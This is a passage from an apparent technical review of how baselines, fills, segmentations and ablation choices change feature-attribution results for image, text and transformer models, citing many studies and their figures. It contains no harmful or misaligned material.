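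Merging the head and the body into one segment leaves only two units to add. Each is added last in half of the orders, so each scores 1/2. The merged segment scores less than the 2/3 its two parts had together, and the tail's score rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although the tail, the network and the fill have not changed.

In this example every unit gets an equal share, however many parts it contains. If the output had required only the head and the body, their total would have been 1 with or without merging. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) traces the discrepancy to higher-order interactions between features inside a group and features outside it.

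In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) prove that a group's score equals the sum of its members' scores if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. Independence matters because they use conditional fill. In simulations with ten features and a linear model, the group's score and the sum of its members' scores differed more as the correlation between groups rose. Adding products of two features to the model made little difference.

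With more complicated two-feature interactions across groups, they differed considerably even when all features were independent. This is surprising, because the Shapley value divides an interaction between two independent features equally whether or not those features belong to larger groups. Sampling error in the simulation may have caused the difference.

Jullum and colleagues think that there is no gold standard for grouping features, and that it may help to explain the same prediction with several groupings. Groups of features in a table have names that a reader can judge, such as a driver's track record or the details of a car, but superpixels usually don't.

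### The Owen value and partition trees

The *Owen value* divides a merged unit's credit among its members. It works like the Shapley value but only allows orders in which a unit's members arrive consecutively. With the head and body as a unit, four of the six orders remain. The tail is last in two of them, and the head and the body are each last in one.

| Division | Head | Body | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
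| Three separate parts (Shapley value) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Head and body merged (Shapley value) | 1/2 together | | 1/2 |
| Head and body as a unit (Owen value) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Body and tail as a unit (Owen value) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The Owen value again scores each part separately, but it doesn't restore the scores of 1/3. The grouped parts still have a total score of 1/2, and grouping the body with the tail instead makes the head the most important part.

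SHAP for images applies the same idea to a tree of regions, each of which splits into two smaller ones. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write the rule as

Ωᵢ(Q, T) = ½ Ωᵢ(Q ∪ T₂, T₁) + ½ Ωᵢ(Q, T₁).

Here T is a region that splits into T₁ and T₂, pixel i lies in T₁, and Q is whatever the method is already keeping. The score of a pixel in T₁ is the average of its scores with T₂ visible and with T₂ hidden. The method applies the same rule inside T₁, and so on down the tree. When it reaches a region it will not split further, it divides the change in output equally among the pixels there.

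The number of model runs needed to expand every branch grows as 4 to the power of the tree's depth. In practice, the program has a fixed budget and concentrates its splits on the regions with the most credit, using two new runs for each split.

The standard SHAP tree cuts each rectangle in half across its longer side. ShapBPT instead builds its tree from the bottom up. Starting with single pixels, it repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

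(colour range)² × area × √perimeter,

so that regions tend to follow the outlines of objects.

Rashid and colleagues compared the two trees on an artificial model whose output is the share of an object's pixels that are visible. The rectangular tree needed much more computation than the colour-based tree to produce similar results. Because this model has no interactions, both trees would give the same scores if split down to single pixels. The experiment therefore shows that the colour-based tree finds the outline sooner. With a real network, the two trees could still disagree after unlimited computation, as the two Owen rows in the table do.

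In a user study, 20 students ranked four kinds of heatmap for four photographs. Heatmaps from the colour-based tree came first in 51% of the rankings, and those from the rectangular tree in 6%. The students said they liked the clear, crisp look, but the crisp outlines come from the photograph's colours and may not match what the network uses.

### Experiments that change the segmentation

Pihlgren and Främling tested how much each step of the process matters. They explained the predictions of three convolutional networks for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using more than 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling, mask smoothing and attribution formula. They always used the average colour of the data as the fill, fading it in towards the centre of each segment. The target was 49 segments for both the grid and SLIC.

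To score a heatmap, they covered the picture step by step, once starting with the least important pixels and once with the most important. The score is the average output in the first run minus the average in the second, in percentage points. In the table, "prediction difference" is the average drop in output when a segment is hidden, and RISE uses the average output when the segment is visible. SHAP, like LIME, fits a linear model here. The last two columns spread the segment scores smoothly over individual pixels.

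| Formula | Grid, by segment | SLIC, by segment | Grid, by pixel | SLIC, by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference | 14.9 | 17.1 | 16.5 | 17.6 |
| LIME | 15.0 | 17.4 | 16.8 | 18.2 |
| SHAP | 14.6 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 18.3 |
| RISE | 15.8 | 18.0 | 17.8 | 18.8 |

When each segment had one score, switching from the grid to SLIC added 2.2 to 2.9 points, while the four formulas differed by at most 1.2. Pihlgren and Främling conclude that researchers often credit the formula for differences that come from the other steps. The contrast was weaker when each pixel had its own score. SLIC then added 1.0 to 1.6 points, and the formulas differed by up to 1.3.

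Sampling had a larger effect than either. With randomly chosen masks, RISE scored 16.0 with 50 samples and 25.6 with several thousand. The formula did matter when there were few samples. With 50 random masks, LIME and SHAP scored only 6.8, estimating about 50 numbers from 50 model runs.

Knab and colleagues also found that the segmentation mattered more than the formula. They combined five segmentations with four versions of LIME to explain a network's predictions for 100 photographs, each divided into about 21 segments. Each explanation consisted of up to three segments. The table shows how many photographs passed each test, as a range over the four versions.

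| Segmentation | Hiding the explanation changes the class | Showing only the explanation keeps the class |
|---|---|---|
| Segment Anything | 72–74 | 73–77 |
| SLIC | 39–40 | 74–75 |
| Quickshift | 33–35 | 64–68 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71–74 |
| Watershed | 44 | 77–79 |

Segment Anything was far ahead in the first test but not in the second. A likely reason is that hiding three object-shaped segments often removes the whole object, whereas hiding three superpixels leaves enough of it to recognise. Its explanations were also somewhat larger. People rated them highest, at an average of 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.0 to 3.3 for the others.

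These tests measure the quality of the heatmaps, not how far the highlighted region moves. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring movement. It applies LIME with a black fill to a network that sorts scanned pages into types such as invoices and budgets. Many pages in this data set carry an identification code that reveals their type, and earlier studies had shown that networks rely on it.

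On 15 of 60 pages, LIME ranked the code first when the segments were text boxes found by character-recognition software. With SLIC segments, the code was among the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other 10, its average rank was about 39 and its lowest was 71. SLIC tends to merge such a small code with the blank paper around it, so someone using it to look for shortcuts would probably have missed this one.

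The comparison is one-sided, because Telnoff and colleagues chose the 15 pages based on the text-box result and did not report pages where the code ranked highly only with SLIC. They also measured how closely the rankings from repeated LIME runs agreed, and scored the rankings on insertion tests (higher is better) and deletion tests (lower is better).

| Segmentation | Agreement between runs | Insertion | Deletion |
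|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one segment | 0.875 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes, rest of page in a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Agreement was generally higher with fewer segments, since LIME then has fewer weights to estimate. The coarse grid was the most consistent, although it isn't designed for documents. The text boxes did best in the other two tests, but LIME cannot attribute anything to ruled lines or margins when it uses them, because these lie outside every box. Their scores on both tests became much worse when the rest of the page was added as one more segment, so part of their success may come from excluding that area.

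A segmentation algorithm's settings can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Schallner and colleagues measured the overlap between LIME's top segment and a hand-marked area on 85 images of malaria-infected cells, where 1 is a perfect match. Quickshift scored 0.52 with its default settings and 0.89 after tuning, while SLIC scored 0.96 and compact watershed 0.98. They had tuned the settings to maximise this overlap, so the high scores mainly show that a segmentation can be made to fit the parasites. They expect compact watershed to do worse on large, uneven features.

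Segment size is a serious problem in large images. On a tissue scan 100,000 pixels wide, each square of a fixed 16 by 16 grid is more than 6,000 pixels wide, and a small tumour may barely affect the square's average content. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) starts with 16 squares and divides a square into quarters only if hiding it changes the output enough. On scans with marked tumours, this method separated tumour patches from healthy ones with a score of 0.949, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME scored 0.744 and SHAP's rectangular tree 0.736. The methods also differed in how they filled hidden regions and how many times they ran the model, so segmentation explains only part of the gap.

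### When the fill restores the missing half

Danese and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss redundant evidence. If either of two regions is enough for the classifier, hiding only one barely changes the output, and the search may skip the smaller regions within it. Filling a hidden region from its surroundings can also create this redundancy when a segment boundary runs through an object.

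Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for a complete dog and 0 for an empty background. Suppose also that an inpainter restores the whole dog when any segment of it is visible and paints background when no segment is visible. The scores then depend on how many segments the dog is cut into.

| Segments covering the dog | Occlusion | Linear fit to random masks | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
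| 2 | 0 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| 4 | 0 each | 1/8 each | 1/4 each |

The inpainter undoes every occlusion, as it did with the snow around the husky, so both halves score zero. The linear fit is a simplified LIME in which every segment is hidden half the time. A quarter of the dog matters in this fit only when the other three quarters are hidden, which happens in one mask out of eight, so each quarter scores 1/8. A segment elsewhere with a score of 0.2 would now outrank every part of the dog, even though the dog alone determines whether the output is 0 or 1. The Shapley scores still add up to 1, but each quarter scores lower than the whole dog did.

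A grey fill would have the opposite effect on occlusion if the classifier needed the complete dog. Hiding either half would reduce the output to 0, so both halves would score 1. Comparing two segmentations under one fill therefore does not show how they would compare under another.

Real inpainters can reconstruct an object from much less than half of it. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) describes a photograph of rose hips in which a superpixel covered the fruit but left traces just outside the superpixel's edge. The inpainter used these traces to paint the fruit back in, and the classifier stayed confident. When the researchers widened the hole by 8 pixels on every side, the inpainter produced background and the confidence dropped sharply. The wider hole also removes a strip of the neighbouring segments, so a segment's score includes the effect of some of its neighbours' pixels.

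Blur has a similar effect, because colours from the visible half spread into the hidden one. Even a plain colour can fail if it is the segment's own average, which LIME can use as a fill. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) notes that this may do little more than blur the picture. Superpixel algorithms are designed to produce segments of nearly uniform colour, and the more uniform a segment is, the less this fill removes.

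One way to detect an object split across segments is to hide neighbouring segments together and check whether the output drops by more than expected from their separate scores. Another is to repeat the explanation with different boundaries, since an object that one segmentation cuts in half may be whole in another. *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021) treats a single set of superpixels as insufficient, so its method analyses several sets independently and merges the results into one ranking of pixels. But merging hides how much the separate heatmaps disagreed, and the result still depends on which segmentations were used.

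## Reference values for text and for activations inside a network

Text is already divided into words or word pieces, called *tokens*, so there is less to decide about where features begin and end. Choosing a replacement for a missing token is harder. A pixel can be set to black, but every word in a vocabulary means something, and most language models have no input value that represents a gap.

A language model first turns each token into an *embedding*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. An attribution method can therefore swap the token for another one, or change the embedding directly to numbers that match no token.

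### Stand-ins for a missing word

| Stand-in | What the model receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding | a list of zeros | matches no token, so training never included it |
| Padding token | the filler that brings short texts up to a common length | models normally ignore it, so its embedding may be arbitrary |
| Mask token | a marker for a hidden word | works only if training included it |
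| Deletion | a shorter text | the remaining words may be ungrammatical |
| Another word | an ordinary sentence | the new word adds its own meaning |

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero embedding as the reference for text. Training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small values, so they treat zero as the limiting case of an unimportant word, though they acknowledge that it is not a valid input. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no discernible pattern in the integrated gradients scores for a question-answering example, and suggests the zero reference as the most likely cause.

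*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues against using the padding token as a baseline because its embedding is untrained and could happen to lie close to a real word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also argues against it, but because training may have changed the embedding. Both prefer the mask token. Models such as BERT learn to guess hidden words, so the mask token should be about equally close to every word. In a test on texts containing only mask tokens or only padding tokens, the model's output was 0.07 for 100 mask tokens and 1.12 for 100 padding tokens. The output was 1.36 for a single mask token and 1.40 for a single padding token, so even the mask token is not neutral in very short texts.

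Most chatbots run on autoregressive models, which predict each token from the earlier ones and usually have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token as the reference for a model that was trained throughout to fill in masked tokens. It points out that autoregressive models never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information.

Deletion works with any model, but whether it tests a word fairly depends on the word. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" is a fair test because the sentence remains fluent and now means the opposite. If "film" is deleted instead, the result is "the was not good", and a change in the output may come from the broken grammar.

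Replacing the word with another keeps the sentence intact. If a language model picks the new word based on the surrounding ones, the replacement is a conditional fill, and the original word gets little credit if its context already implies it. A person can also pick the new word to ask a specific question, for example by changing "Eiffel Tower" to "Colosseum". Sarpong and Commey list a paraphrase of the whole sentence as another possible reference. Since a good paraphrase keeps the meaning, the scores would mostly reflect the wording.

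### Finding a planted word

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) tested whether the reference changes which word scores highest. It planted made-up words in three collections of text and let them determine the label, for example whether a film review counted as positive. When only the planted words could reveal the label, BERT models trained on these texts were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained without the planted words were right 50% of the time. An attribution method applied to the first group ought therefore to rank the planted word first.

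The table shows how often integrated gradients did so for BERT when a single word determined the label.

| Reference | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding | 29% | 59% | 41% |
| Padding token | 79% | 28% | 36% |
| Mask token | 71% | 99% | 69% |

The mask token was best overall, but padding did better on the short reviews. With the zero reference, integrated gradients did exactly as well as gradient-times-input in all nine tests, so averaging the gradients along the line did not help. For an LSTM, an older kind of network, every reference found the single planted word at least 99% of the time.

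Using the size of the plain gradient, which needs no reference, identified the single planted word 99% of the time for BERT on all three collections. For the LSTM on the Wikipedia comments, it worked only 37% of the time, so dropping the reference does not always work either.

For LIME, which hides random groups of words, the mask token was usually not the best replacement. In one test, the label depended on a planted word only when a second one was also present. On the short reviews, LIME found 88% of these planted words when it replaced hidden words with the unknown-word token, and 62% when it used the mask token. The paper suggests that this is because the unknown-word token appeared when BERT was trained on the labelling task, but the mask token did not. Deleting the hidden words gave lower scores on average than replacing them.

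Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, reached a different result with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Their model rates how strongly a text expresses agency (the pursuit of goals). They compared zero, mask, padding and average embeddings as references on tweets, film reviews and personal stories. For each reference, they removed the highest-scoring words and measured how much the rating changed. The four references performed similarly, but the mask token was consistently the worst. They chose zero, partly because the model's rating at that reference was closest to zero for most text lengths.

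The planted words are better evidence about which word should score highest, because the answer is known. But they are unusual words with unusually strong effects, and the two studies explained different models. A developer would have to repeat the comparison on the model being explained before trusting any of these references.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* gives each word its own reference, the same sentence with only that word masked, so the rest of the text stays readable throughout. Because the references differ, the scores no longer satisfy completeness. In the tests by Aghababaei and colleagues, this method took about ten times as long as ordinary integrated gradients and did better on only one of two measures, and only for texts of up to about ten tokens.

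### Replacing one neuron's activation

The same question arises inside a network. Researchers test whether a component matters by *ablation*: they overwrite its activation and see how the output changes. The component may be a single neuron, an *attention head* (which moves information between positions in the text), or an *MLP block* (a group of neurons that processes each position separately).

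Suppose a neuron has activations of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 10 on five inputs, and the model's output rises by 1 whenever the activation rises by 1. Take one of the inputs where the activation is 4.

1. *Zero ablation* sets the activation to 0, and the output falls by 4.
2. *Mean ablation* sets it to the average over the data, which is 5, and the output rises by 1.
3. *Resample ablation* copies the activation from another input. If that input is the one with 10, the output rises by 6, and if it is the one with 3, the output falls by 1.
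4. *Optimal ablation* uses the constant that does the least damage over all five inputs. If damage means the average size of the change in output, the constant is 4, and here nothing changes.

So the same neuron on the same input appears to raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Averaging the size of the change over all five inputs gives the neuron's overall importance.

| Replacement | Average change in output |
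|---|---|
| Zero | 5 |
| Mean | 2 |
| Another input, at random | 2.8 |
| Optimal constant | 1.4 |

Replacing the activation with zero gives the largest number mainly because the neuron's activation is never near zero. Most of that activation is constant across inputs, so later layers can rely on it. The other three replacements keep most of this constant part and remove only what varies between inputs.

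No formula gives the optimal constant in a real network. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate components, starts from the mean and adjusts the constant by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. The optimal constant depends on how the researcher measures damage. If the researcher squared the changes, the best constant in the example would be the mean, 5.

Li and Janson (2024) introduced this replacement in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* to separate two kinds of damage. *Deletion* is the loss of the activation's information about the input. *Spoofing* is the harm done by the new value, which may make the network treat the input as a different one or put the network in a state that never occurred in training. Any replacement that doesn't depend on the input deletes all of that information and does at least as much damage on average as the best constant, so Li and Janson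 count the excess as spoofing. In the example, spoofing would account for 3.6 of the 5 under zero ablation.

They measured the excess in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on a task called *indirect object identification*. The model has to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". For the median attention head or MLP block, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation.

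The ranking of the components also depended on the replacement. Li and Janson compared each ranking with the one from a replacement made for this task, which copies activations from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero, about 0.83 for mean and resampled activations, and 0.907 for the optimal constant.

This is a strong argument against using zero ablation to measure lost information. But using the constant that does the least damage is also a choice. In the example, the constant 4 is exactly right for three of the five inputs, so the neuron seems irrelevant for them, even though the model may still need it to tell them apart from the one with 10.

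### The other prompt

When the replacement comes from another input, the result depends on that input. In *activation patching*, researchers run a model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and on a corrupted one. They then rerun the corrupted prompt with one component's activation replaced by its value from the clean run. If the model answers "Paris" again, the component probably matters.

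Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways to corrupt a prompt: adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words, and replacing those words with similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for another landmark. With noise, a group of MLP blocks around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL seemed to be where the model recalls facts. With replaced words, the peak in the patching effect was a fifth to a half as high and hardly stood out.

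Adding noise and swapping names also found different attention heads in the sentences about John and Mary. On clean sentences, the heads that copy a name to the output gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Noise split their attention almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21), while swapping the names only reversed the pattern. Restoring the heads that normally direct their attention brought back the whole effect after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda take this as tentative evidence that noise disrupts how the network normally works, and they recommend replacing words where possible.

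Even then, the results depend on which words change. Changing only the second "John" missed most of the three main name-copying heads, while changing the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three with almost every technique. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that patching finds only components that respond differently to the two prompts. For example, replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden can reveal components that tell the two people apart, but not those that recognise a political leader, because both prompts contain one.

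### How faithful is a circuit?

A *circuit* is a subset of components that researchers believe carries out a task. To test it, they ablate everything outside the circuit and check how much of the model's behaviour remains. For the sentences about John and Mary, *faithfulness* is

100% × (the circuit's preference for the correct name) / (the full model's preference),

where the preference is the raw score of the correct name minus that of the other one.

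Researchers had reported a faithfulness of 87% for a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated the test with small changes, and the results ranged from below 0% to above 100%. Resample ablation gave lower values than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically clear only for ablating whole components, not the connections between them. Ablating connections gave much higher values than ablating components. With mean ablation, faithfulness also rose as more sentences were included in the average.

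The choice of replacement can change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny network compiled from a known program, so they knew how it worked. At each position, it outputs the share of earlier characters that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection seems unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection becomes part of the circuit. Three automatic search methods that used resample ablation had seemed to make mistakes on this network because their results were compared with the circuit defined by zero ablation. All three perfectly recovered the circuit defined by resample ablation.

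Miller and colleagues conclude that the replacement partly defines the task. For the sentences about names, mean ablation tests only what determines which name the network outputs, given that it outputs one. Zero ablation also tests the mechanism that makes the network output a name at all.

Li and Janson found that circuits with 1,000 connections had 32% lower loss under optimal ablation than under replacement with the same sentence using other names, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. They infer that small circuits explain more of the model's behaviour than earlier tests suggested. But part of the gain may come from the constants, because training hundreds of them together could let the network make up for what the circuit lacks.

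*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports that zero and mean ablation caused strongly correlated drops in accuracy in tests of circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The correlation was 0.97 for circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, and 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits made of single neurons, depending on how the neurons were selected.

The effect sizes still changed with the type of ablation. One of their measures was how much more performance on a task drops when its own circuit is ablated than when another task's circuit is. For one set of neuron circuits, the average gap was 29.4 percentage points with zero ablation and 36.1 with mean ablation. In Llama-3.2-3B, it rose from 19.9 to 32.2. Their general conclusion, that neuron circuits are much more specific to a task than circuits of larger components, held under both types of ablation.

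This is compatible with the 2024 results. Li and Subramani removed the circuit and left the rest of the network intact, while the faithfulness test removes nearly everything outside the circuit, so many more replaced values can interfere. They also kept the circuits fixed when they switched the replacement, so their comparison did not vary the reference used in the scores that selected the components, which was a corrupted prompt.

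*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) kept only a subset of attention heads and ablated the others in Llama models adapted to languages with little training data. Faithfulness varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation. In the larger model, keeping a comparison set of heads labelled "near-zero" gave the highest faithfulness for several languages under zero ablation, although removing that set did much less harm than removing the circuit. The paper explains that other heads can perform the same function as the circuit, or that zeroing the heads outside the set removed interference.

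### Features that are usually off

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many learned directions, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Zero seems like the natural reference for a feature because it means the feature is absent, whereas zero is an arbitrary value for an ordinary neuron.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained simple classifiers on 32,768 features from layer 7 of GPT-2 small to predict whether a film review was positive. About 87% of the feature values were zero. With a zero reference, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input would give all of these values a score of zero, so the absence of a feature could never count as evidence. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore used the average over 100 training texts as the reference.

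If the reference value is a feature's average, the feature can receive an attribution even when it is absent, but usually a small one. Suppose a feature has the value 2 in 5% of texts and 0 in the rest, so its average is 0.1. It differs from the reference by 1.9 when present and by −0.1 when absent. In a linear classifier, its attribution is therefore 19 times as large in magnitude when it is present as when it is absent.

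This may help to explain one of Xie and Al-Moubayed's results. They added a sentiment word to some sentences and deleted one from others, then checked whether the scores identified the changed features. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.792 for additions and 0.520 for deletions. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. They avoided using the original sentence as the reference because the scores would have been proportional to the changes they were supposed to detect.

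A reference from a paired prompt leaves out even more features, because any feature with the same activation in both prompts scores zero. When Li and Subramani scored the 425,984 sparse features of Gemma 2 2B against corrupted prompts, only about 10,700 to 31,100 features per example differed between the two prompts.

To check their scores, Xie and Al-Moubayed set one feature at a time to zero and measured the change in GPT-2's output. This changes nothing for a feature that is already zero, even if the feature received a score for being absent. They compared SHAP scores for the sentence being explained with scores averaged over 2,000 sentences. The table gives the average rank correlation between the size of a score and the size of the effect.

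| Classifier and features tested | Scores for this sentence | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, all candidates | 0.41 | −0.27 |
| Linear, active features only | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Small neural network, all candidates | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| Small neural network, active features only | 0.08 | 0.37 |

The scores for the individual sentence seemed far better when the test included inactive features. Without those features, the advantage disappeared for the linear classifier and reversed for the neural network. Much of the advantage had come from knowing which features were active.

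Unlike setting a feature to zero, adding a fixed amount to it also tests features that are off. With this intervention on the last token, the size of the averaged SHAP scores correlated with the size of the effects at 0.26 to 0.28 across 116 features. The signs of the scores did not reliably predict whether the output would rise or fall.

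## Whether benchmark scores can pick the right reference

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a real network, so researchers often compare references and methods by removing features and measuring how the output changes. Much of the evidence for blur paths, spectral paths and inpainted fills consists of scores from these tests.

### How deletion and insertion curves work

A *deletion curve* tracks the output as features disappear.

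1. Rank the features by attribution, highest first.
2. Replace the top feature, or the top few per cent of the pixels, with fill values. Run the model and record its output for the class.
3. Replace the next features as well, and continue until nothing of the input is left.
4. Average the recorded outputs. A low average is good, because it means that the output fell early.

An *insertion curve* starts from an input made entirely of fill and restores the features, highest-scoring first. Here a high average is good. Both tests use only the order of the scores, so it makes no difference whether the top feature got 90% of the credit or 11%.

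Both tests also need their own fill rule. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) follows the usual practice of filling with zeros for deletion and with a blurred copy for insertion. If someone uses these tests to compare a black reference with a blurred one, each test already uses one of the two candidates as its fill.

### The best order depends on the fill

The effect appears even in a linear model with two features, such as 3·x₁ + x₂, whose output at the input (1, 4) is 7. The two features have only two possible orders, and the table shows the sum of the two outputs that each order produces.

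| Fill used in the test | x₁ removed first | x₂ removed first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 4 + 0 = 4 | 3 + 0 = 3 | x₂ first |
| The values (0, 2) | 4 + 2 = 6 | 5 + 2 = 7 | x₁ first |
| Original value plus noise averaging −0.5 | 5.5 + 5 = 10.5 | 6.5 + 5 = 11.5 | x₁ first |

If the deletion test replaces a feature with zero, the output falls by the feature's weight times its value, which is 3 for x₁ and 4 for x₂. *Back to the Baseline* proves that ranking features by this product gives the best score in this test for any linear model. Gradient-times-input, occlusion and integrated gradients from an all-zero reference all produce this ranking. If the test adds noise instead, the feature's value stays in place and only its weight matters, so the plain gradient gives the best ranking.

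The proof uses noise between 0 and 1, which averages +0.5 and so raises the output wherever a weight is positive. Removing the smallest weight first therefore gives the lowest deletion score, whereas the paper states that removing the largest first does. The paper's result that the best order depends only on the weights still holds.

The first two rows also let us compare references. In a linear model, integrated gradients scores a feature by its weight times (input − reference), and deleting the feature lowers the output by its weight times (input − fill). When the reference and the fill are the same, these two quantities are equal, so no other reference can get a better deletion score. The all-zero reference scores best when the fill is all zeros, and the reference (0, 2) scores best when the fill is (0, 2).

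### Eleven fills on real networks

*Back to the Baseline* then ran the deletion test on ResNet50, with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. It filled the deleted pixels in 11 ways, including zeros, the average or median colour, random colours, two kinds of noise, shuffled pixels and versions of the picture with scrambled frequency components. The ranking of the methods changed so much from one fill to another that the paper concludes deletion is unreliable for comparing them. The same happened with nine fills on a vision transformer.

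Insertion rankings were much steadier across fills on ResNet50, though less so on the transformer. However, 80% of the insertion score built up while the picture was still far off-distribution, as measured by the network's activations, whereas deletion built up 80% of its score on fairly ordinary pictures. An insertion test starts from pure fill, so the highest score goes to the method that gets the network back to a recognisable picture in the fewest steps. The paper argues that this, rather than the attributions, is why the fill matters less, and that insertion mostly measures how the network handles off-distribution images.

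ResNet50 gave confident class predictions for most of the pictures that consisted only of fill, so even the endpoint of a deletion curve may contain evidence for some class.

A more realistic fill, such as an inpainter's reconstruction of the snow around a husky, creates a different problem because it can hide the difference between a good attribution and a useless one. In one example, one method removed scattered pixels that looked random and another removed coherent regions. The inpainter rebuilt much the same picture from both, so both methods would get similar deletion scores.

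This is why the paper prefers its artificial image, which produces near-zero activations and does not depend on the photograph. The optimiser that makes this image keeps each spatial frequency at its average strength over the data and adjusts only how the frequencies line up. It produced a visibly different image for each of nine networks.

This fill may still rank attribution methods incorrectly, even though it balances removal and realism better. The artificial image differs between networks, so deletion scores from two networks no longer use the same fill. An attribution that used the same image as its reference would probably have the advantage that matching references have in the linear model.

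### Forty removal strategies and a combined score

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, combined five fills with four numbers of segments, from 25 to 5,000, and two differently trained versions of ResNet50. They used each of these 40 strategies to rank several attribution methods and a random order on 100 photographs. Removing the most important segments first gave 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first gave 23.

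Changing how a benchmark removes and fills image segments can move integrated gradients from best to worst. In a comparison with plain gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, where the fill came from training images, it ranked best when the test removed the most important segments first and worst when the test removed the least important first. Filling the gaps with realistic content from a diffusion model reversed both results.

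Blücher and colleagues rank the strategies by hiding a growing number of random segments and averaging the network's probability for the original class. They call this average the *reference-out-of-model-scope score*. A high value means the network can still use the segments that remain. Filling with the diffusion model gave the highest values, and on a vision transformer it had much the same effect as dropping the patches altogether. The choice of fill affected the score most, typically changing it by 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of segments, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the segments' shape.

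For strategies with low scores, the random order consistently beat established attribution methods, which is good evidence that those tests are broken. But when a strategy scores high, the original class may remain likely either because the network copes well with the gaps or because the fill left or restored the evidence it was supposed to remove. *Back to the Baseline* measures how well a fill removes information by a closely related quantity, the fall in the class scores. So a steep fall counts as success in that paper but as a sign of unreliability in the other, and we can't tell from the output alone which reading is right.

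Blücher and colleagues also propose a way to avoid the choice. Suppose removing segments at random gives an average probability of 0.3. An attribution can then lower the average by at most 0.3 when the most important segments are removed first, and raise it by at most 0.7 when the least important are removed first. With a gentler fill the two limits might be 0.6 and 0.4, but they always add to 1. The *symmetric relevance gain* therefore adds the two improvements, which is equivalent to subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score with the same fill in both.

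This reduced the number of rankings from 17 and 23 to 7, and the remaining disagreements involved only neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The score also varied less across the 40 strategies. For layer-wise relevance propagation, its variance was 0.0005, compared with 0.011 and 0.013 for the two one-sided scores.

*Back to the Baseline* repeated the calculation on 14,000 explanations, using 10 fills and 12 attribution methods, and found that the rankings still depended on the fill. It attributes the difference to the earlier set of fills, few of which remove information thoroughly.

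Another reason, suggested by the linear model, is that subtracting one score from the other corrects for how much a fill changes the input overall, but not for which features it changes most.

| Fill used in the test | Combined score, x₁ ranked first | Combined score, x₂ ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10 − 4 = 6 | 11 − 3 = 8 |
| The values (0, 2) | 12 − 6 = 6 | 11 − 7 = 4 |

Which order is better still depends on the fill. The combined score improves on either score alone, particularly for comparing quite different methods, but it cannot make a test neutral between two references.

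### When the test uses the same fill as the attribution

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* includes an early example with a real network. It computes integrated gradients with several references for 1,000 correctly classified photographs, then removes the highest-scoring pixels by either setting them to the mean or blurring them. Uniform noise and training images were among the best references in both versions of the test. The blurred reference did equally well when the test removed pixels with a blur of the same strength. One question in the article is whether the noise reference would have done even better if the test had replaced pixels with noise.

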